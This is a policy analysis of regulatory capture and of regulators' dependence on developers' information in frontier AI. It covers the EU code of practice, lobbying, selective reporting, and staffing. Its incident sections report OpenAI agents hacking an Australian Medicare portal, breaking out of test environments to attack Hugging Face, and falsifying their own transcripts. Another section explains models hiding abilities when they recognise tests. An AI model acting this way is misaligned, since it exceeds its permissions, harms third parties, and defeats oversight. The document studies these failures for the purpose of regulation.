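Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose capture far too readily. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways. Olney predicted that the commission would increasingly take the railways' view as it got older. The letter is only a forecast by an interested party, but scholars have often quoted it as evidence that the railways captured the commission.

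One test for regulatory capture requires a researcher to first give an account of the public interest that is specific enough to be proved wrong. The researcher must then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted. The researcher must also show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

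A company may benefit from a rule because it was lucky or because officials made a mistake, so the benefit alone doesn't prove capture. Carpenter and Moss admit that such a demanding standard of proof will miss some real cases. They consider the defunct Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airlines' entry into the market, the closest to a proven American case, but they have doubts even about that one.

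The public interest is the hardest part to establish. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking for it in the statutes a legislature has passed. Capture then means that special interests have shifted policy towards the industry and away from the statute's purpose. This approach is practical, but it cannot detect capture if the industry captured the legislature first.

Capture also comes in degrees. Under what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, the industry reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it entirely. They suspect weak capture is fairly common.

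### The EU code of practice

The best-documented dispute about capture in frontier AI so far concerns the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The AI Office organised four working groups under independent chairs, with almost a thousand participants, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* reports that 13 experts appointed by the Commission led the process.

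In March 2025 a group of members of the European Parliament protested to Virkkunen, the EU technology commissioner, about the latest draft of the Code of Practice and urged her to reject any code that failed to protect society from systemic risks. A month later, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *Coded for Privileged Access*. Based on insider interviews and lobbying papers, it claims that large technology companies had structural advantages from early on and used them to get a much weaker code. CADE's summary names Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI as the companies with privileged access. The European Writers' Council, which took part in the process, made a similar complaint in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025).

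The campaigners also objected to the consultancies that the Commission had hired to support the drafting. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports a complaint to the European Ombudsman that these firms had conflicts of interest.

The Commission said publicly in 2024 that it would hold separate workshops for model providers because the code was mainly addressed to them. The AI Act offers some support for this, since Article 56 lets the AI Office invite all providers to take part in drawing up codes, while civil society groups and academics "may support the process". Extra access for developers was therefore part of the design. The Commission did not break its own rules by granting it, but critics can still argue that the design favoured the industry.

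Companies and their allies complained that the code was too strict. Project DISCO, a site run by a technology trade association, said the drafting went wrong early by ignoring the AI Act. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, called the rules overly prescriptive and possibly dangerous, and said members of civil society led the working groups.

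The final code came out in July 2025, two months late. Companies had also pressed the Commission to postpone enforcement of the Act itself, but it refused, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

Carpenter's method would define the public interest by the AI Act's stated aims. These include both promoting the use of AI and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, so people who favor either aim can cite the Act in support.

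There is decent evidence of a shift on human rights. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports that successive drafts diluted the code until protections for human rights became optional. A change between drafts doesn't prove much by itself, because an early draft can go further than the law requires, which is roughly what Project DISCO alleged. But the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, so it is hard to present this change as a return to the statute. For other changes, the comparison with the statute is less clear.

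The companies' intent is easy to establish. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign the code without significant changes, and that Google cast doubt on its participation. These threats were effective because the code is voluntary and would have been of little use to the Commission if no major developer signed it.

The evidence is weakest on whether lobbying by companies caused the changes to the Code. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) mentions that the US government also sent the Commission a letter of objection. The Commission was already cutting back digital regulation and had dropped a planned law on liability for AI. The expert chairs may also have found some of the companies' arguments convincing. Any of these could have produced the same text, though they could also be further results of lobbying.

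The case for weak capture on fundamental rights is fair but not proven, and the case for strong capture is poor. The code still contains duties that burden developers. EPRS (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, lists five measures on copyright, including one to respect website owners' reservations when collecting data. Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players* reported that Meta, Google and OpenAI were all still undecided about signing a day after the code was published. Meta eventually refused, which would be surprising if the industry had written the code for itself. The Act also binds companies that don't sign.

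### Two studies of AI companies' influence

Wei and colleagues held their 17 expert interviews in January and February 2024, before any rules on general-purpose AI were in force in the US, UK or EU, so the study is now useful mainly as history. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose models. Each saw a table of ways an industry can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI.

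Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. It means getting officials to discuss the problems and solutions that the industry prefers. For example, companies argued that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, or offered their own safety policies as a model for the law. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through universities in 10, and managing information, usually by withholding it, in 9. Flooding officials with information came up in only one.

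These results show what informed outsiders believed companies were attempting, but not whether the attempts worked. Most interviewees didn't think capture had yet happened in the US. The sample was small and not random, and showing interviewees a table of mechanisms probably encouraged them to find examples.

Birhane and colleagues looked for mechanisms of regulatory capture in 100 news articles. Seven researchers first met weekly for ten months and drew up a list of 27 mechanisms, ranging from lobbying and bribery to "playing victim" and exaggerating what AI can do. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters stories published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. They found 249 instances, and 11 articles had none. The most common justification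 was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 per cent of articles.

The coding involved a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They agreed on a final list through discussion, but we can't tell from this whether another team would arrive at the same one.

The choice of articles also affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the forum and 3 per cent of those from Reuters, so the overall count of 249 can't measure how common these tactics are.

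Many of the instances would fail the Carpenter and Moss test anyway. The list includes disregarding existing law, for instance by breaching copyright, but a company can do this without steering the regulator or trying to. Birhane and colleagues' study is a useful catalogue of attempts, but they say it doesn't measure how far capture occurs. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, one of the researchers also accepts that they cannot show a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

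### What companies spend

Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large companies. SOMO says that the technology giants now lobby in the EU on a larger scale than finance, energy or chemicals. The €35 million figure covers all technology rules, so the share spent on AI is unknown, and it leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral.

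American figures specific to AI are older. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023, with industry hiring 85 per cent of them. One of their interviewees said that 77 per cent of senior Commission members' registered meetings on AI in the same year were with industry.

Campaign donations in the US are much larger. Birhane and colleagues report that Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, gave $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 elections. He had many reasons besides AI. A more direct case is a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. It has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry.

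Spending is good evidence of the intent and action that the third part of the Carpenter and Moss test requires, but not of success, since companies may spend most when they expect to lose.

### Do developers want strict rules or weak ones?

People accuse AI developers of regulatory capture in two ways that seem incompatible. Opponents of regulation say the big developers want strict rules because smaller rivals can't afford to comply, while campaigners say these companies want weak rules or none.

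The first charge applies Stigler's theory to AI. It became popular after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate in 2023 for an agency to license powerful models. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that companies such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He would rather courts apply general law on fraud, contracts and harm than legislatures write new statutes for AI.

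The economist Kip Viscusi noted in 1992 that large American textile firms stopped asking for changes to a strict rule on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it. He thought they had come to value the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule might have survived because of inertia, broad public support or the general difficulty of changing American law.

For AI, there is more evidence that companies weaken regulation than that they use it against competitors. Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study worried about rules that were too weak, and only three discussed the use of regulation against competitors. One of the three said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Another said that developers had not yet turned their models into successful products, so they had no market to protect. The second reason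 is now less convincing, but the first still has some force for frontier models.

The companies' requests in Europe also fit the second charge better. People interviewed by Wei and colleagues described industry attempts to raise the computing threshold in the EU AI Act and to widen its exemption for open-source models. A developer that wanted to burden smaller rivals would have asked for a low threshold that caught more of them. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less keen on it in private.

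The same rule can be weak for leading companies and strict for everyone else. One expert told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what the company already does. It then avoids any new expense while its competitors have to catch up. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, Küsters warned of something similar in Europe, where the code might merely legitimise existing practices under the influence of US companies.

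The two charges call for different remedies. If developers have captured regulation to exclude rivals, repealing it may help. If they have captured it to weaken it, repeal gives them the rest of what they wanted, and the better response is to strengthen the rule or the body that enforces it. One way to tell which has happened is to check whether the rule requires leading developers to do anything they weren't already doing, and whether it applies to smaller companies.

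## What happens when a regulator relies on companies for its information?

A regulator can't check whether a rule makes a developer do anything new without knowing what the developer did before, and usually only the developer can provide that information. The developer holds the training data, which would show, for example, whether a model was trained on papers about engineering viruses or on the questions in a test it later passed. It also holds its internal test results, including unpublished ones, and the usage logs, which record what people and agents did with the model. The developer may be the only party that knows about an incident, because the victim may not notice an intruder who only reads some files.

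A regulator that asks a company only for what the company knows will miss whatever the company hasn't looked for, even if its own systems recorded it. In two incidents in 2026, one at a government health portal in Australia and the other at the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's systems had recorded its agents' activity for weeks before OpenAI acted on it.

### Levels of access

The most limited form of access a regulator can have is a written report from the developer. The report may cover things that no outside test would find, such as how the developer trained the model and what went wrong during training. But it includes only what the developer knew and chose to write down, and the regulator has nothing to check it against.

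A regulator can query the public model and compare the results with what the company reports. Anyone with an account can check whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model lacks the knowledge or whether training and filters block the answer. Public access also doesn't cover models that a developer uses only in-house. The agent in the Australian case and most of those that attacked Hugging Face ran on internal models that no outsider could have queried.

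Testing a model with its safeguards off measures what it can do without refusals getting in the way. Such a test can prove that the model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, because the testers may not have found the right prompt or given the model enough time. It also doesn't show what users have been doing with the model.

Logs do reveal that, though they are hard to read. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the Hugging Face attack, three researchers had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens (fragments of words) long. They had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. Logs can also be false. In about 7 per cent of those transcripts, the agents under investigation had made the record inaccurate.

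With the model's weights, a regulator can run the model on its own machines as often as it likes, without the developer watching. It can also retrain the model slightly to draw out abilities that ordinary prompts miss, and study the model's internal activity. Researchers can't yet read a model's abilities reliably from its weights, so most of the benefit is better testing. Weights also contain no record of what anyone did with the model, so a regulator that had the weights of OpenAI's agent but no logs would not have learned about the Australian breach.

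Investigators can therefore learn different things from logs and weights, and may need both to investigate an incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For a more thorough inquiry, METR would add experiments that remove parts of the training data to test whether those parts caused the behaviour.

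### Misleading without lying

A company can mislead a regulator without writing anything untrue. It can report that a model passed its final safety test but omit that three earlier versions failed. It can hand over only the reassuring transcripts, or delay a report until the model is already on sale. It can also frame a fact so that readers draw the wrong conclusion. "The model found the flaw in two of 50 attempts" sounds safer than "an attacker would probably find the flaw in an afternoon", though both may be true.

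A company can select what a regulator sees without any bad intent, as when an engineer searches the logs for a few obvious keywords and sends over the results.

Selection is the easiest of the four to quantify. Models respond differently each time, so suppose a test exposes a model's dangerous ability in 30 per cent of runs. One run picked at random misses the ability 70 per cent of the time. If the regulator sees five independent runs, there is a 17 per cent chance (0.7<sup>5</sup>) that all five miss it.

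If the company does the five runs itself and reports one of its choice, it can show a clean result 99.8 per cent of the time. The exception is when all five runs expose the ability, which has a probability of 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or 0.24 per cent.

The effect on what the regulator should believe is just as large. Suppose that the regulator initially sees a 50 per cent chance that the model has the ability, and that a model without the ability always gives a clean result.

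| What the regulator sees | Chance of a clean result if the ability exists | Chance that the ability exists, after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| One run picked at random | 70% | 41% |
| All five runs | 17% | 14% |
| One of five runs, picked by the company | 99.8% | 49.9% |

A test run that found no problems provides almost no evidence of safety if the company chose which run to report, even though the run is genuine. The regulator's best defence is to know how many runs there were, so that it can ask for the rest and treat a refusal as a warning sign. One way to learn the number is to require developers to register tests before running them, as drug companies must do for many clinical trials.

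More test runs also make it easier to detect an ability, provided the regulator sees every run. If an ability appears in 30 per cent of runs, nine runs give at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The same chance requires 299 runs if the ability appears in only 1 per cent of them.

### Models that recognise a test

That calculation assumes the model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use, which frontier models don't always do. Suppose the model recognises that it is being tested in 80 per cent of runs and hides the ability in those runs. The ability then appears in only 6 per cent of runs (30 per cent of the remaining 20 per cent). A regulator that sees all five runs now misses it 73 per cent of the time instead of 17 per cent, and needs 49 runs rather than nine to reach 95 per cent confidence. If the model recognised every test, no number of runs would reveal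 the ability.

Testers can respond by making tests look more like ordinary work, or by checking results against logs of real use. They can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so they worked on falsifying the record of their actions. METR found no sign that they tried to falsify their written reasoning, where they often discussed the cheating openly. The reasoning of later models may not be as readable.

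### The Medicare portal

The Australian government learned about the breach of its health portal from the company responsible. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events, in Australian time, from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November:

- **19 June:** An internal OpenAI agent is researching medical spending. It fails to get non-public data from one government institute, then hacks into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieves public and non-public data.
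- **12 August:** By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the intrusion, after a review spanning billions of training and evaluation runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails an address at which Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, takes security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** Agency staff find the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline.
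- **19 September:** The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear about the breach.

The news therefore took 83 days to reach the government. OpenAI apparently didn't know for up to 54 of those days, but had known for at least 29 by the time the government found out. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", which suggests that the company had been waiting for more information.

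The email is also an example of framing, whether or not OpenAI intended it. It described a "security vulnerability" and said that an OpenAI model had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions. That was accurate, and the email also listed what the model had accessed, but it reads more like a helpful tip about a flaw in the government's software than a report that the company's agent had broken in.

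Services Australia rated the incident as low impact and told the minister in a briefing on 18 September that the breach had no regulatory implications. Its security team was still checking the logs that day to make sure the agent had done nothing beyond what OpenAI had described. The low rating may well have been right. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister calls the impact relatively minor, and OpenAI found no evidence that its model had reached patient records. But for the first few days, the government had little information beyond the company's own account. OpenAI agreed at the October hearing that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

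### The Hugging Face breach

The July attack on Hugging Face was much larger, and OpenAI let outsiders investigate part of it:

- **May:** OpenAI's agents begin using unauthorised message boards during training.
- **26 June:** A model gains administrator access to an internal software store, for the first time according to OpenAI.
- **8 July:** Agents taking a hacking test set up a message board inside that store.
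- **11 July:** Hundreds of agents turn to attacking Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses the incident.
- **29 July:** OpenAI agrees terms for an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group.
- **26 August:** OpenAI and the investigators publish separate reports.

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. A regulator that relied only on developers for information would have learned of the attack late.

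Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they hid it. The agreement excluded four subjects that a regulator would probably want to start with: how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, and how good the company's own inquiry was.

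The researchers received nearly complete transcripts and spoke to nine OpenAI staff in some depth. They could not run the main model involved, search OpenAI's systems themselves or examine the training data, so they had about half of what METR thinks such an investigation needs. They also used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts. Agents running on that model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it misled them.

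They could check whether the transcripts were complete. They took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. In the final set of transcripts, they found the exact action behind 93 messages and a probable author for six more. They had to take other points on trust, including OpenAI's statement that it never intended to release the main model.

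This check had already shown that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts was incomplete. For the first two visits, OpenAI had supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. When the researchers tried to trace 15 messages about the attack, they could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the 285 transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then provided about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

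The researchers learned only from the larger set that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the first set to hide this, and it didn't have to invite the researchers back. METR had been willing to publish based on the smaller set, with a warning about the gaps.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR states that the company made no undisclosed cuts that mattered to METR's conclusions. But it admits that some of its judgement calls in drafting were affected by the concern that a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. A public investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about that. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,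 reasoning*, argued that the law should force companies to accept inquiries after serious incidents, on the model of the US agency that investigates air crashes.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation has a longer record of companies checking their own work for a regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, lets certain Boeing employees approve parts of Boeing's designs on the agency's behalf. Boeing pays and manages these employees.

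Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving false readings. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for about 18 months. Their final report, published in September 2020, blamed Boeing for withholding information and the FAA for weak oversight.

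Boeing withheld some of its own test results from the FAA. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation of MCAS in a simulator, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Certification rules generally assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the result, but none of them reported it to the agency.

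Boeing also played down how new MCAS was. In 2013 its staff worried that calling it a new function would lead to more certification work and pilot training, so they decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed to this. In 2016 the FAA allowed Boeing to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, unaware that Boeing had since made the system more powerful and extended it to low speeds.

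By August 2017, Boeing knew that an alert meant to warn pilots when two sensors disagreed didn't work on most of its 737 MAX aircraft. It didn't tell the FAA until more than a year later, after the first crash.

Delegation contributed to these failures because the people who were supposed to inform the FAA depended on Boeing for their careers. In a 2016 internal survey cited in the House report, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. An AI developer's safety staff are in a similar position when they write the risk assessments that a regulator reads, but they have no formal duty to represent the regulator.

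Better information would not have solved all of the FAA's problems. After the first 737 MAX crash, the agency's own analysis estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a solution, and the second crash came within five months of the first.

Delegation also has defenders. A committee of experts appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was basically sound. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules. The FAA now has to approve the individual employees who act for it, manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and managers who interfere with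 the FAA's representatives face fines.

### Remedies and what they cost

The obvious remedy is a legal duty to disclose, which the EU already has and Australia is only considering. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that, under the recommendations accepted in November, officials are to consider deadlines for reporting AI incidents, but the recommendations create no duty yet. OpenAI has told the Australian parliament that it would support mandatory reporting.

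If OpenAI had been required to report the Medicare breach within three days of discovering it, the Australian government would have learned of it by about 15 August instead of 10 September. But that deadline would not have shortened the weeks it took OpenAI to discover the breach. To shorten those, the law would also have to require developers to search their own logs, which is expensive when there are billions of runs.

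Reporting deadlines are also easy to miss. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of the 165 data breaches that Services Australia had to report to the privacy regulator. The agency reported 117 of them at least 50 days after learning about them. Someone also has to read the reports when they arrive. OpenAI's email went unnoticed for a day and a half, then took another week to reach the AI Safety Institute.

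A regulator that runs its own tests can rely less on companies' reports, but the computing costs can be high. METR estimates that in the six days it spent on one incident, it used about $400,000 worth of computing services, which OpenAI provided for free. Testing also requires access that a developer can't withdraw. In the United States, developers can limit what outside evaluators see and stop working with them altogether, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

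An Australian parliamentary committee went further and advised the government to place independent experts inside leading developers to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). These experts could see which tests a company runs and which it leaves out of its reports, so this would be a good way to counter selective reporting. But experts who work with a developer's staff every day may come to think like them, which is the cultural capture that Kwak described in banking.

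Whistleblower channels, such as the AI Office's, are much cheaper. They are most useful when someone inside a company knows about a problem that management is ignoring. The missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack may have been an example, but in the Medicare case nobody seems to have known until August. Most of the risk falls on the whistleblowers, who could lose their jobs and sometimes valuable shares. The regulator also has to investigate tips that turn out to be wrong.

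Penalties for misleading answers help enforce the other remedies, and in the EU a developer can already be liable to a fine for giving one. These penalties work best against statements that a regulator can prove false. Omissions are harder to punish unless the regulator asked a precise question or the law lists what a company must report. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, but less than a tenth of that was a criminal fine, and the settlement came nearly two years after the second crash.

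Heavy penalties can also discourage companies from looking for problems. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it went looking, and a company that expects punishment for whatever it finds has a reason not to look. Australia may try to avoid this. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of local news coverage, says that companies that report promptly are likely to get some protection from penalties. A sensible rule would probably punish hiding an incident much more severely than the incident itself.

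### Developers' objections

Developers object that disclosure could expose their trade secrets. OpenAI removed details from METR's report on these grounds, including how it had trained the main model, and limited verbatim quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. Rivals could learn from such details, but that is a stronger reason to withhold them from the public than from a regulator that must keep them confidential. Some risk would remain, because an official who has seen a developer's methods may later work for a competitor.

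The objection about security is harder to answer. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its safeguards, and each copy held by a regulator gives thieves another target. Records of how agents broke into a system could also help the next attacker. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the attack and barred its own researchers from using it. That was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the model would do the same thing again.

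A regulator can reduce these risks by working on the developer's premises, so that weights and logs never leave the building. But the developer then controls the machines the investigators use, and may be able to watch what they look for. METR's researchers wrote part of their first draft at OpenAI, and after they left, OpenAI had to send it to them.

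## What staff does a frontier AI regulator need, and can it keep them?

Three researchers took about four weeks to investigate and write up the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator must be able to do such work while also testing new models, inspecting developers' security and preparing legal cases. The number of staff it needs depends mostly on how many models developers release and how closely it examines each one.

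### The mix of work

A frontier AI regulator needs machine-learning engineers to build tests and try to elicit each model's capabilities. Some results need other experts to judge them. If a model describes how to make a virus more infectious, a biologist has to assess whether the method would work. Security specialists check how hard it would be to steal the model's weights. Lawyers compare developers' documents with the law and defend the regulator's decisions in court. Investigators reconstruct incidents from logs and interviews.

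The mix of technical specialists, lawyers and generalists a regulator needs depends on whether it examines products itself or supervises others who do. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, eight of them American. Technical specialists make up more than 70 per cent of the teams that assess medical devices at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but at most about 5 per cent of the office that oversees credit-rating agencies. The paper also reproduces an older count of lawyers and monitors, such as inspectors, at US agencies. Monitors are 98 per cent of the two groups combined at the FDA and 3 per cent at the Federal Trade Commission, which works mainly through legal cases. An AI regulator that only reads developers' reports could manage with lawyers and generalists, but one that tests models needs a staff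 more like the FDA's.

### A headcount from a caseload

Suppose ten developers each release two major models a year, and the regulator tests each model for the four dangers that, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, the European Commission has singled out: help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and mass manipulation. If four engineers spend three weeks on each danger, they need 48 person-weeks per model. Scientists add 16 person-weeks, and lawyers and analysts add 8, which brings the total to 72 per model, or 1,440 a year. If each person has about 40 weeks a year for this work after leave, training and meetings, the regulator would need about 36 people to do it.

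| Work | Assumed load | Person-weeks a year | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 20 releases, 48 person-weeks each | 960 | 24 |
| Domain science | 20 releases, 16 each | 320 | 8 |
| Reading documents and checking compliance | 20 releases, 8 each | 160 | 4 |
| Security inspections | 10 developers, 20 each | 200 | 5 |
| Incident investigations | 5 incidents, 60 each | 300 | 7.5 |
| Formal proceedings | 3 cases, 80 each | 240 | 6 |
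| New tests, management, support and cover for vacancies | Half as much again | 1,090 | 27 |
| Total | | 3,270 | About 82 |

The staffing estimate depends most on the number of releases and the time spent on each. With 40 releases a year, the regulator needs about 136 people. If it also spends twice as long on each release, it needs about 244.

A regulator staffed for the average workload over a year can be short of people in busy months. The 32 testers and scientists in the table can finish two models in four weeks. If four developers release models in the same month, the regulator needs twice as many staff for this work, or two of the models have to wait. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping some spare capacity, or a pool of accredited outside experts the regulator can call on quickly.

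### Published estimates

Most published estimates of the staff the EU needs fall between 100 and 200 people. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) attributes the same number to an open letter from eight think tanks, which may well draw on Pour Demain's work. Dagens PS's article *EU blir världens AI-polis* gives a figure of more than 150, apparently from the AI researcher Théophile Touzet. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the whole Act.

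Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, asked for more than 200 people in the two enforcement units by the end of 2025. *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) supports that number mainly by comparison. The Commission had promised 200 people to enforce its law on online platforms, and the British institute already had over 150 without a law to enforce. These comparisons suggest that 200 was affordable, but they don't show that the work required that many.

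The two units had 71 people in July 2026, fewer than the lowest total above, and not all of their work concerns frontier models. The Office also supervises some finished AI systems, including those built into very large online platforms. The Commission estimated that this would take 53 extra people, according to a Council of the EU document. If those 53 have to come from the same two units, fewer than 60 of the roughly 110 people expected by the end of 2027 would be left to work on the models.

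Stein and colleagues estimated how many auditing staff an AI regulator would need by looking at existing US agencies. They divided the number of auditing staff at each agency by the revenue of the industry it oversees, then applied that ratio to a generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. An AI regulator would need 600 to 900 auditing staff at the ratio for aviation, 100 to 200 at the ratio for medical devices, and fewer than 30 at the ratio for credit ratings. They concluded that a jurisdiction like the United States may need hundreds.

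Revenue is a poor guide to workload. If AI revenue quadruples, this method's staffing estimate does too, even if the same few developers release the same number of models. The highest estimate, 1,250 to 2,000 people, is based on cybersecurity at nuclear plants, where 36 officials oversee a very small market, which Stein and colleagues put at $0.36 billion. That is 100 officials per billion dollars, but their calculation uses 67. The method also assumes that each agency has the right number of staff. The aviation estimate is based on the Federal Aviation Administration's roughly 1,800 auditing staff, who did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes. Stein and colleagues call their figures rough and say they did not measure whether the agencies were effective.

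In early 2024, they also asked 11 people who work on AI audits how much labour each part of an audit takes. By these estimates, if the risks are high, each of the four hardest kinds of test would require 10 to 100 people for a month in the near future. These tests were expert attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour, attempts to draw out hidden abilities with extra software, studies of how people interact with a model, and assessments of the model's effects on society.

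If the table above used the bottom of that range for testing and science, the total would rise from 82 to about 164 people, close to Pour Demain's figure. With the top of the range, it would rise to more than 1,300. The experts disagreed, or were unsure, by a factor of about eight because nobody has settled how much testing a frontier model needs. A regulator of 100 to 200 people seems reasonable for this caseload, provided it accepts tests near the bottom of the range.

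### Evidence from bank supervision

These estimates don't show that a regulator with more staff achieves more. The best evidence on that comes from banking, where two studies compare similar lenders that received different amounts of supervision.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, studied an office move that disrupted the supervision of savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which were American lenders that took deposits and mostly made home loans. In 1983 the office that supervised thrifts in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. About three-quarters of the supervisory staff did not move with it, and the number of examinations fell by roughly a third. The rules stayed the same, and thrifts elsewhere kept their supervisors, so the comparison isolates the effect of supervision better than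 most.

The thrifts that lost their supervisors grew faster than others and moved into riskier assets, such as commercial property loans. Their failures later cost more. The staff loss was unrelated to how risky these thrifts already were, so it more likely led to the risk-taking than resulted from it.

The study's main weakness is that the events it covers all happened in one region. Texas had an oil and property boom followed by a crash, which would have encouraged risky lending and made failures expensive under any supervisor. Commercial banks in the same states offer a check, since they faced the same economy under different supervisors. The study also can't separate the effect of losing staff from the effect of losing their experience, because the office had to replace officials who knew the local thrifts with newcomers who didn't.

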